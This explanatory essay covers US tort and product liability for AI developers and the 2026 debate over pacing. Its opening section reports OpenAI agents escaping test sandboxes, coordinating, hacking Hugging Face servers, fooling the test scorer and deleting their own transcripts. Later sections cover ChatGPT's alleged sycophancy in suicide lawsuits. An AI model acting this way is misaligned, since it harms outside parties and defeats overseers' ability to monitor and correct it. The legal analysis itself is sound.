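# Developer liability for harm caused by AI, and whether slowing down should reduce it

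## The 2026 dispute over liability and slowing down

Developer liability is the body of law on when a company that trained an AI model must pay for harm the model causes, such as injuring someone, emptying a bank account or breaking into a company's computers. In the United States, most of it is tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation for civil wrongs. Judges worked out most tort rules in cases about carriages, factories and cars, and have only begun to apply them to AI.

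In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the improvement of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up. Officials in Washington replied that a developer that slows down must still pay if its AI causes harm, and accused the companies of seeking an exemption from liability. The essay that began the argument had asked for a different kind of legal protection, and much of the dispute since then has come from confusing the two.

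### The attack on Hugging Face

The dispute began with a test that went wrong in July 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was running AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. An agent is a model that works toward a goal over many steps, using a computer as a person would. Each agent should have worked alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access, but about 1,200 got out, according to *AI Pacing Agreements* by the law firm Holland & Knight. Roughly 95 percent of those ran an internal OpenAI research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

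According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, the agents found a way through OpenAI's research infrastructure to reach the internet and one another. They set up projects on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged about 70,000 messages and files. By 10 July one agent had found login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, exposed on the public internet and shared them with the group. An agent later used those credentials to chain together several exploits and run any code on several of the company's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Others worked on fooling the program that scored the test, and the agents learned to "spoof, edit or delete" the transcripts of their own activity. Ben Bernstein, a manager at the security firm Huntress, traced the episode to roughly 200 tasks that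 OpenAI's researchers had set but no agent could complete.

The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the agents had been hacking through other systems for two months before they reached Hugging Face, and nobody noticed. OpenAI limited the investigators to the week of the attack and let them into its offices for only a few days. OpenAI's own 38-page report covers the whole period in less depth. In any later lawsuit, a court would want to know what the company could have seen in the earlier weeks, and the evidence on that comes largely from OpenAI itself.

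OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and slowed down after causing the harm. It paused one form of training, slowed other development and suspended work on its next model, Astra. The financial harm was small. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Hugging Face did not sue, and that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted $100 million worth of computing power and the full record of the agents' activity. At the end of September, a public interest law group sued instead, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court order to stop the agents hacking again. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

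### The exchange of September 2026

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave two reasons for slowing down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly behaved group of agents could do. Amodei conceded that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Similar but milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he thought every developer of frontier models, the most capable at the time, should behave as if the attack had been its own.

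The plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators employee-level access, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours, but President Trump rejected it.

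David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March, answered the next day in a post reprinted by the conservative news site Townhall (2026). He told the companies to "go ahead", arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier and needed no one's permission to slow down. But he told them to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended so that they could "form a cartel", or that they needed a "regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". Product liability rules make manufacturers and sellers answer for harm from defective products. Sacks thought these rules already gave the companies a selfish reason to be careful, because they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled "a truly damaging cyberattack". On this view, a company that slows down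 is protecting itself, and the public owes it nothing for doing so.

On 15 September, Representative Juan Vargas, a California Democrat, asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent at a House Financial Services Committee hearing what the administration was doing about AI safety. According to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, Bessent replied that the one thing the government should not do was give the labs "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for". He said the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". When Vargas pressed the point, Bessent said the companies wanted to slow down together and were then asking, "please give us a waiver on liability". He urged both houses of Congress not to consider a waiver.

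Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, spoke the same day. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted companies could be sincere in asking for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so they could agree to limit development. At an event in Washington he said more bluntly, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." His complaint was about competition and did not address injured people or their lawsuits.

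### What the companies asked for

Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver, which lets competitors cooperate in ways that competition law might otherwise forbid. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support", and specified in a footnote "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Elsewhere in the plan he wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Lawyers also read this as a request for a waiver. Miller (2026) writes that it would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

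The reason for such a request is the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of many such agreements against their harms, but not when rivals simply agree to restrict output. Holland & Knight's lawyers warn that courts could treat an agreement among AI companies to improve their models more slowly as this kind of restriction, in which case a safety motive would probably not make it legal. A court would view a plan to fund safety research jointly, with each firm setting its own timetable, very differently.

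OpenAI was less concerned. Altman said it would not wait for an exemption (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*), and four consumers have since cited the remark in an antitrust suit against the companies. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exception that would let companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data.

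A waiver is very different from the liability exemption that Bessent refused. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI obtain a waiver and agree to hold back their next models for six months, and during that time a model already on sale wires a customer's savings to a stranger. The waiver would protect the two companies against a claim that their agreement had deprived buyers of better models, but it would not affect the customer's claim for the lost savings. If the companies had a liability exemption instead, the customer might recover nothing, and the companies would still break the law if they agreed on a pace.

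In Bessent's defence, an antitrust waiver does remove a liability, because a company that breaks the Sherman Act can owe damages, and the four consumers want three times their losses. But he spoke of creators answering for what they build, and Amodei had not asked to escape that liability. OpenAI's record gave better grounds for the suspicion, since the company had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Amodei wanted rules for every US frontier company because they would bind "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Such regulation was another ground for suspicion, because a company that has passed an official test may later argue in court that it did everything the state required. Sacks's phrase about an approval process that "supersedes" product liability points to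 that danger. He kept it separate from his complaint about antitrust, while Bessent treated the two as one.

Anthropic gave its clearest answer in November, when Amodei (2026) proposed federal legislation on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that regulation should neither replace nor weaken existing tort liability, and that companies should answer for the harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care. "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability," he wrote. He also rejected the view that liability is enough by itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, quoted the passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agreed on both points. Because Amodei's position bases liability on fault, it leaves open whether a company that had slowed down would find it easier to show that it had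 been careful.

### How a tort claim works

In a tort case, the injured person (the plaintiff) sues the person or company they say is responsible (the defendant). No prosecutor takes part and nobody goes to prison. A plaintiff who shows that the claim is more likely true than not wins money, or sometimes a court order such as the one the law group wants against OpenAI.

An AI accident can involve several possible defendants, since one company may train the model, another build a product on it, and a third person use the product. A plaintiff may sue all of them and leave the court to divide the blame. A customer has usually accepted terms of service that may limit what they can claim, whereas a bystander such as Hugging Face has accepted nothing. The columnist Aditya Sinha, in The New Indian Express, used this fact against the argument that the market already punishes unruly AI. The agents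 attacked outsiders, and customers changing supplier does not make a developer pay for an outsider's loss, whereas a lawsuit can, though only after the damage is done.

The two main kinds of claim differ in what the plaintiff has to prove. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the defendant owed that care. If a courier glances at his phone and hits a cyclist, the cyclist can recover damages from the courier, and usually from his employer, by proving that a careful driver would have watched the road and that the lapse caused the injury. If the courier was driving attentively and the cyclist swerved into his path, the cyclist recovers nothing, however bad the injury.

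Under strict liability, a company can be liable for harm even if it took care to avoid it. If a demolition company's blast cracks a neighbour's wall, in most US states the company must pay even if it measured every charge correctly and followed every rule, because courts hold those who carry on abnormally dangerous activities responsible for the resulting damage. The neighbour has to prove that the blast cracked the wall, but not that the company made a mistake. Makers of defective products also face a form of strict liability, and the European Union will extend its version to standalone software from 9 December 2026, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

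Either negligence or strict liability could apply when an AI agent empties a bank account. Under negligence, the account holder must identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and this one did not, such as longer testing. The developer's pace may then be evidence for either side. Under strict liability, a slow developer and a hasty one owe the same for the same loss, so slowing down reduces liability only if the extra caution prevents some accidents.

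Which rule applies depends mostly on the states. American tort law is largely common law, which courts make by deciding cases, and each state has its own. A court in Texas need not follow one in California, though judges often borrow from each other. State legislatures can change the rules, as the Illinois bill would have done for that state. Congress can override them for the whole country, which lawyers call preemption, and this is why Bessent addressed his warning to both houses. Until lawmakers act, the legal scholar Ramakrishnan writes in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, the common law of torts will largely govern frontier AI development. He defends negligence as the main basis for liability, though scholars have mostly preferred other rules.

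Scholars also disagree about how large a role lawsuits should play in governing AI. Ramakrishnan, Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should have a secondary role, filling the gap until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability has the advantage of dealing directly with the core problem, which is that developers can impose risks on people outside the company.

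A winning plaintiff can receive two kinds of damages. Compensatory damages aim to put the victim where they would have been without the harm, and cover medical bills, lost earnings, repairs and often pain. If an agent destroys records that cost $2 million to rebuild, the compensatory award is about $2 million. Courts can add punitive damages to punish the defendant and deter others, but ordinarily only for conduct much worse than carelessness, such as knowingly ignoring a serious danger. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensatory sum. That limit matters for AI because a near miss may do little damage while revealing an enormous risk, as Amodei believed the Hugging Face attack had done. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil discusses changing tort law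 so that people could sue AI companies over disasters that were nearly catastrophic.

Opponents of a liability exemption for developers that slow down argue that a developer should pay for the harm its AI causes however fast it worked, because the prospect of paying keeps it careful. Supporters argue that a developer that slows down gives up revenue to make other people safer, and that too few will do so without some relief from liability.

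## Negligence and the speed of development

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused an injury, and that the law compensates that sort of injury. No court has limited how fast developers may build AI, so haste matters only if it leads a developer to skip precautions.

### Duty

Duty is usually easy to establish in a negligence claim. Anyone who creates a risk of injury to people or damage to their property must take reasonable care to avoid it. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) conclude in the RAND report *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* that this duty already applies to AI developers.

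The victim does not need a contract with the developer either. Until the early twentieth century, only the dealership could sue a car's manufacturer over a defect, because only the dealership had bought from it. New York's highest court abandoned that rule in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), and other states followed. As Lawfare explains, both the driver and a pedestrian injured by the car could then sue the manufacturer. Like the pedestrian, Hugging Face was a third party when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers.

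Developers owe a narrower duty of care when the victim has lost only money. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) explains that courts often dismiss claims for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury to a person or damage to property. Courts worry that such claims could multiply without limit, and they think contracts are a better way to settle who bears the loss. Some courts make exceptions, notably for data breaches. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer because its developer was careless. Under existing negligence law, the consumer probably has no claim against the developer, and the same rule could defeat a claim by a customer whose savings an agent wired to a stranger. He wants courts to close the gap by requiring developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be torts or crimes if a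 person did them. Unless courts adopt a duty like this, the customer could lose the case without the judge considering how fast the developer worked.

### Breach and the Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is negligent for failing to prevent an accident when the burden of prevention (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). The case arose in January 1944, when a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York harbour after a tug's crew had adjusted the mooring lines. The barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller holed its hull, and sank with its cargo. Its attendant had been ashore since the previous afternoon, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak and call for help. Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame. He concluded that, with the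 harbour crowded with wartime traffic, it was fair to require the owner to keep someone aboard during working hours.

Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so lawyers and economists usually compare the burden of a precaution with the reduction in the probability of harm (P), multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Suppose a developer has finished a model and could spend six more weeks testing it, at a cost of $300 million. If released now, the model has a 0.5% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster in the coming year, and the extra testing would lower that chance to 0.1%. The delay would therefore reduce the expected loss from $500 million to $100 million, a reduction of $400 million. Under this test, skipping the delay would be negligent at a cost of $300 million but not at $500 million.

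The answer depends on numbers that nobody knows well. With a burden of $300 million, the delay is worth its cost only if it cuts the risk by more than 0.3 percentage points. If testing had brought the chance of disaster down to 0.3% instead of 0.1%, it would have prevented only $200 million in expected harm, and the same decision would not have been negligent. No developer can measure the chance of an unprecedented disaster that finely. Jurors rarely see the formula anyway. Judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful company would have done, and the experts on each side argue about the likelihood of the harm, its size and the cost of avoiding it.

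Whether a developer should delay also depends on what other precautions are available. Suppose the invented developer could instead spend $50 million on monitoring that cuts the risk from 0.5% to 0.15%. With monitoring in place, six weeks of testing would remove only another 0.05 percentage points. That reduces expected harm by $50 million, which no longer justifies the $300 million cost of delay, so the company can release on time. If it releases on time with neither precaution, it is negligent even if it proves that the delay would have been too expensive, because the plaintiff will point to the monitoring.

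The burden is society's loss from the delay, which may differ from the developer's lost revenue. If customers buy a rival's model during the six weeks, some of the developer's $300 million goes to the rival and is no loss to society. But a delay may also deprive users of benefits that never appear in the developer's revenue, such as earlier diagnosis of a disease. Ramakrishnan considers the ability to count such benefits one of the main strengths of negligence law. A developer that slows down therefore has useful evidence for a jury, particularly if it can say what it did with the time, but it can still lose the case by neglecting a cheap repair.

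### When every competitor is in a hurry

A developer accused of rushing will probably answer that it tested for as long as its competitors did. Hand rejected a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*. In March 1928 two tugs, including the *T. J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges along the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so the crews missed weather reports that would have sent them into harbour. Most tug owners did not supply receivers at the time, but Hand still held the owner liable. He wrote that a whole trade might have been too slow to adopt a new device, and that courts, not the trade, decide what care requires.

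Common practice still matters under this rule. The RAND report finds that courts give significant weight to what an industry normally does. If most developers test a model for dangerous abilities before release, a developer that does not will struggle to defend itself unless it has done something equally rigorous. Matching its rivals helps a developer's defense, though a jury may decide that they were all careless. Choi adds that the law would not expect a developer to use cutting-edge research that few people in the field have adopted. A plaintiff who argues for an experimental method of finding hidden dangers in a model therefore has a harder case than one who can point to a precaution that was cheap and widely available, like the radio receivers in Hand's case.

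Through custom, pacing can also affect the liability of companies that take no part in it. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all began spending an extra two months testing each new model, someone injured by a fourth company's model could cite their practice as evidence that the fourth company had been careless. The RAND report recommends that safety-minded developers raise the standard for everyone in this way, by publicising new procedures and having industry bodies adopt them. This approach needs no new legislation, but developers that agreed among themselves to the extra two months would have to consider the Sherman Act.

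Choi thinks customary care, the standard courts apply to doctors and lawyers, may suit AI better, at least for now, because methods are changing fast and no single test of reasonableness would fit everyone. Under this standard, courts ask whether the professional followed an established practice, and they accept a minority school of practice as well as the dominant one. A developer that matched its rivals' speed would then have a much better defence than the owner of the *T. J. Hooper*. Plaintiffs could still win over practices that anyone can see are unacceptable, and experts would have to testify about what the custom was.

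### The claims that OpenAI rushed its testing

Lawsuits over deaths linked to ChatGPT contain the most direct claims that a developer hurt people by hurrying. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to their complaint, which Ramakrishnan quotes, Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024 to beat Google's Gemini by one day. They say the company "compressed months of planned safety evaluation into just one week" and that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

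Other families have made similar allegations. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court ordered that twelve cases against OpenAI be coordinated. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs criticise both the haste of the launch and the model's "sycophantic design", its tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes the eight cases in the original coordination request, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Four of the eight also allege negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a safety statute, here California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, counts as a breach of duty. On that theory the families do not have to prove anything about how long OpenAI tested the model.

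OpenAI had already been accused of rushing. In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that employees had described a one-week schedule for testing GPT-4o. A spokesperson replied that the company had not cut corners on safety but conceded that the launch had been stressful for staff. In its November 2025 response to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the boy's death. It attributed the death to his own misuse of the product and wrote that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

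If the families prove the one-week schedule, they will have good evidence of breach but not a complete case. Jurors are likely to ask why a company departed from its own safety plan, and wanting to beat Google by a day is an unattractive answer. Still, they could believe that the original plan was generous and that a week was enough for the risks anyone then foresaw. Documents showing what the testers expected to find in the remaining months would strengthen the families' case. Ramakrishnan expects plaintiffs to keep looking for such documents whatever the liability rule, because evidence of bad conduct tends to increase awards for pain and suffering and makes punitive damages possible.

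### Slowing down after an accident

A company that slows down after its AI has hurt someone might fear that a plaintiff will use the change as evidence of fault. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence partly prevents this. If a company takes a measure after an injury that would have made the injury less likely, the plaintiff cannot use the measure to prove negligence, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The main reason is that people should be able to prevent further accidents without weakening their legal defense.

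The rule still lets a plaintiff use the measure for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible when the defendant disputes it. If a developer testified that competition made a longer test period impossible, the plaintiff could reply that the company adopted one a month after the accident. The rule also covers only changes made after the injury in the lawsuit. If a developer doubles its testing time in September because of a July accident, and an older model tested under the old schedule injures someone else in December, the December victim can tell the jury about the September change. Most courts also admit evidence of what a different company did after an accident, so a plaintiff suing one developer may be able to cite another's slowdown.

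California's rule is narrower. Section 1151 of its Evidence Code excludes later precautions as proof of negligence or culpable conduct, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's supreme court decided that the section does not apply to strict product liability claims. The jury could therefore hear that the manufacturer had switched a gearbox part from aluminium to iron after an accident. The court doubted that a mass producer would leave a dangerous part in place and risk many more lawsuits just to keep evidence out of one case.

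The difference matters for OpenAI, which faces suits in both systems. Engadget's *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI* quotes a spokesperson saying that after a school shooting in Canada, the company improved how it assesses threats of violence and detects people who return after a ban. The victims are suing in federal court, where Rule 407 should keep them from using those improvements to prove negligence or a defect. The Raines are suing in state court. If OpenAI improved ChatGPT's handling of suicidal users after their son's death, the *Ault* rule would let them use the change as evidence for their strict product liability claim, but the judge would instruct the jury not to treat it as proof of negligence.

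### Causation

A plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. When the complaint is about speed, the plaintiff must explain what the extra time would have changed. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch*, an 1899 Pennsylvania case, a tram driver was exceeding the town's speed limit when a rotten tree blew down on his tram. The town argued that at a lawful speed he would not have been under the tree at that moment. The court rejected the argument because driving fast had done nothing to make the tree fall. Similarly, proving that a developer released a model six weeks early would not help a plaintiff if the same model would have passed another six weeks of testing unchanged.

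Negligence also requires proximate cause, a connection between the carelessness and the harm that is close enough to make liability fair. A developer may point to an intervening cause, such as a criminal who used its model to hurt someone. Choi notes that courts have sometimes treated even malicious hijacking of a system as foreseeable, so that it does not break the chain of causation. He thinks the developer's argument is stronger when somebody else has retrained the model so that it behaves very differently. He finds the argument that the AI itself was the intervening actor weak, because a company that releases an unpredictable system without proper controls is responsible for doing so. California has since passed a law that bars defendants from claiming as a defense that the AI acted autonomously.

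According to the RAND report, most American courts hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else's crime if the crime was reasonably foreseeable, but some require it to have been especially easy to foresee. Developers' own safety work may count against them, because a company that has publicly tested for a type of misuse cannot easily claim that it never considered that misuse. The novelty of the risk, however, helps developers. The report predicts that states will disagree about AI as they have about guns.

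Courts also sometimes bar a whole category of claims, even when the harm was foreseeable, by ruling that the defendant had no duty to control other people. Ramakrishnan thinks some limits are justified. He imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a beginner learns enough to hack into a crypto wallet, and doubts that the developer should be liable merely because its model taught the hacker to code. But he also rejects the view, common in the industry, that developers should never be liable for misuse.

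### The Tumbler Ridge suits

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege an automated system flagged her conversations for "gun violence activity and attack planning", an internal safety team recommended a referral to the police, and senior managers vetoed it. She then opened a second account.

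The plaintiffs disagree on how many employees wanted to call the police. Court filings mention two reviewers, while the mother of a wounded girl wrote of twelve employees. OpenAI says the conversations did not meet its threshold for a referral. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that the people making such decisions fail to prioritise safety, and Altman has apologised to the town.

The victims' case on breach is simple. A telephone call takes almost no effort, and Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports that British Columbia asserts in its own suit that one call could have prevented the killings. The real burden is larger, because the company would have to apply the same policy to every account that looked as alarming, with the false alarms and loss of privacy that would follow. Causation is harder to prove. The plaintiffs must persuade a jury that a report in June 2025 would have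 led the police to do something that stopped an attack the following February. They must also answer the objection that the shooter made her own decision. They will argue that her decision cannot excuse OpenAI, because violence by that user was the danger its staff had identified.

OpenAI has mainly argued that it owed no duty of care. If the judge agrees, the case would end before a jury considered causation. On 18 November it asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits. One plaintiff had relied on a California decision requiring psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and its argument that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books. The company also denies that ChatGPT is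 a product. The facts it offers bear on whether the shooting was foreseeable. *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the account's use fell from about 30 messages a day to about three from November 2025, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

The parties also disagree about where to hold the trial. OpenAI says the cases belong in British Columbia because they raise questions of local policing, mental health care and gun regulation. The families have a strong financial reason to stay in California. According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026), Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000, and the families' lawyers say the parents of a child wrongfully killed in British Columbia can usually recover nothing. On 17 December,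 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley will hear the motion to move the cases. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December she ordered the release of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, with only narrow redactions. She has not yet ruled on duty or causation.

These suits do not depend on how quickly OpenAI trained its models, and a slower release schedule would not have led anyone to make the missing call. They matter for pacing because, if a court finds no duty here, developers could cite that ruling in their defense in every case involving a criminal user, including one where proper testing would have revealed that the model could help plan an attack.

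### Damage

Carelessness that causes no harm does not make a developer liable for damages. Choi compares this to a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody, who may get a ticket but owes no damages. If the hypothetical developer skips the six-week delay, it has a 99.5% chance of causing no harm that year and keeping the $300 million. In the other 0.5% of cases it may owe $100 billion, but the RAND report warns that a company can pay only as much as it has.

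### Does negligence suit AI developers?

Choi supports negligence because it examines the people who design, test and maintain an AI system, whereas other rules focus on the system and let its makers distance themselves from it. He also doubts the common argument that strict liability, by making developers pay for all harm, will push them to use what they know about preventing it. If they do not know how to prevent harm at reasonable cost, he writes, strict liability only penalises them. But he accepts that people who think AI is not ready for public release should prefer strict liability. A Jotwell reviewer of his longer article, *AI Malpractice*, interprets Choi as favouring strict liability in the near term and agrees with him.

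Weil thinks that negligence law requires too little of developers. In Noema, he described a developer that does all the standard training and testing before release, after which somebody gets round the safeguards and uses the model to run an enormous internet scam. He argued that the developer would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold, because the plaintiff would have to name a well-established precaution that the company had failed to take and prove that it would have prevented the injury. This is a serious objection for anyone worried about the speed of development, because the most worrying models are the ones for which nobody has yet established the right precautions. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a jury may require more than the industry does, which partly answers the objection, but only if the plaintiff can show that a better precaution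 was available.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because he expects strict liability to make models less useful. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the safe dose of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it will train the model to refuse far too often. Under negligence, it pays only when providing the answer was unjustified. Weil would address this problem by subsidising beneficial kinds of AI with public money, but Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's reasons for blocking that particular answer. He concedes that proving carelessness can be too expensive for victims. When a model does something plainly wrong, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, he would let the jury infer negligence from the behaviour alone, so the plaintiff could reach a jury without proving anything about the testing schedule.

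Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* argues that negligence cannot work here because nobody knows what reasonable care means in software, and warns that tort liability could bring American software innovation to a halt. Choi agrees that attempts to define reasonable software practice have failed for decades, but he is more hopeful about AI, where a small number of companies use similar methods. Data security is a useful precedent because, as the policy group Fathom points out, people already bring negligence claims against companies that failed to install firewalls, encrypt data or fix known weaknesses. Fathom also notes that a court allowed a negligence claim to proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide. That case later settled, so no jury decided what care the company should have taken.

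The RAND report takes no side on whether negligence is the best rule, but it warns that uncertainty about it may make some developers too cautious while others ignore the risk. It advises developers to test rigorously, and *The National Law Review* likewise tells them that documented testing will put them in a much better position in court. But Ramakrishnan fears that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for dangers or disclosing them, because a company that spends six months studying how its model might hurt people also produces six months of records for a plaintiff's lawyer to read. He therefore wants regulators or independent experts to make sure that the investigation happens before release.

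## Product liability for AI models in the United States

In a product liability case, jurors judge the product more than the company's conduct. The plaintiff has to show that the product had a defect when the company sold it and that the defect caused the injury. How long the company tested the product matters only as evidence of the defect or of what the company knew about it. Bystanders can sue as well as buyers. Families who blame ChatGPT for a death usually plead both product liability and negligence, because jurors who think OpenAI was careful may still find its chatbot defective.

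### Three kinds of defect

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design. If one bottle in a million leaves the factory cracked and bursts in a customer's hand, the bottler is liable even if it inspected every bottle with all possible care. The category fits AI badly because a developer runs identical copies of a model for all its users. A corrupted copy would qualify, and a server that ran for an afternoon without its safety filter might too. A more ambitious argument would rely on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. A plaintiff could call any answer that breaks those rules a departure from the intended design, which would make OpenAI liable for harm the answer caused, however carefully it had trained the model. OpenAI could reply that every copy had the same tendency to break the rules, so the tendency is part of the design.

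A warning defect is the lack of an adequate warning about a danger. In California, the company must have known of the danger or been able to learn of it from the best scientific knowledge of the time, as the state's supreme court decided in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991). Defence lawyers writing on Mondaq expect AI companies to argue that they could not have known of the danger and that a warning would not have changed what the user did. They also say a sentence in the terms of service may not be enough, because these claims often depend on how visible a warning was, when it appeared and how often. A warning also protects only the people who see it, and a company whose servers are attacked by a stranger's AI agent may never have opened the developer's app.

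A design defect is a danger that every unit shares, and courts have two tests for it. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Adam Raine's parents rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under the risk-utility test, jurors weigh the design's dangers against its benefits. They usually compare it with a reasonable alternative design, a practical change that would have made the product safer without ruining it or making it far too expensive.

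States combine the tests differently. A Texas statute requires the plaintiff to prove that a safer alternative existed. Florida's supreme court declined to require one in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), an asbestos case, and kept the consumer expectations test. California plaintiffs can use either test, but the state's supreme court limited the consumer expectations test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a case about a driver whose ankles broke when the floor of her car crumpled. The court held that the test applies only where people know from ordinary experience how safe the product should be. Most people know that a chatbot should not help a 16-year-old plan his death. If a skilled hacker hijacked a coding agent, though, a California judge would probably have the jury weigh risks against benefits, with experts on both sides, because few people know how well the agent should resist such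 an attack.

The risk-utility test resembles the Hand formula, since jurors weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. The main difference in California is that once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the developer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks (*Barker v. Lull Engineering*, 1978). If the evidence is evenly balanced, the developer therefore loses, whereas in a negligence case the plaintiff would.

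### What a safer design could be

Plaintiffs who claim that a language model is defectively designed do not have to explain how it works internally, only show that the company could have sold a safer one. The National Law Review reports that some people in the industry nonetheless doubt that the usual design-defect analysis applies to language models at all, because a model is a very large set of numbers that training adjusts together. Nobody can identify the number that produced a given sentence the way engineers can identify the part of a car that failed.

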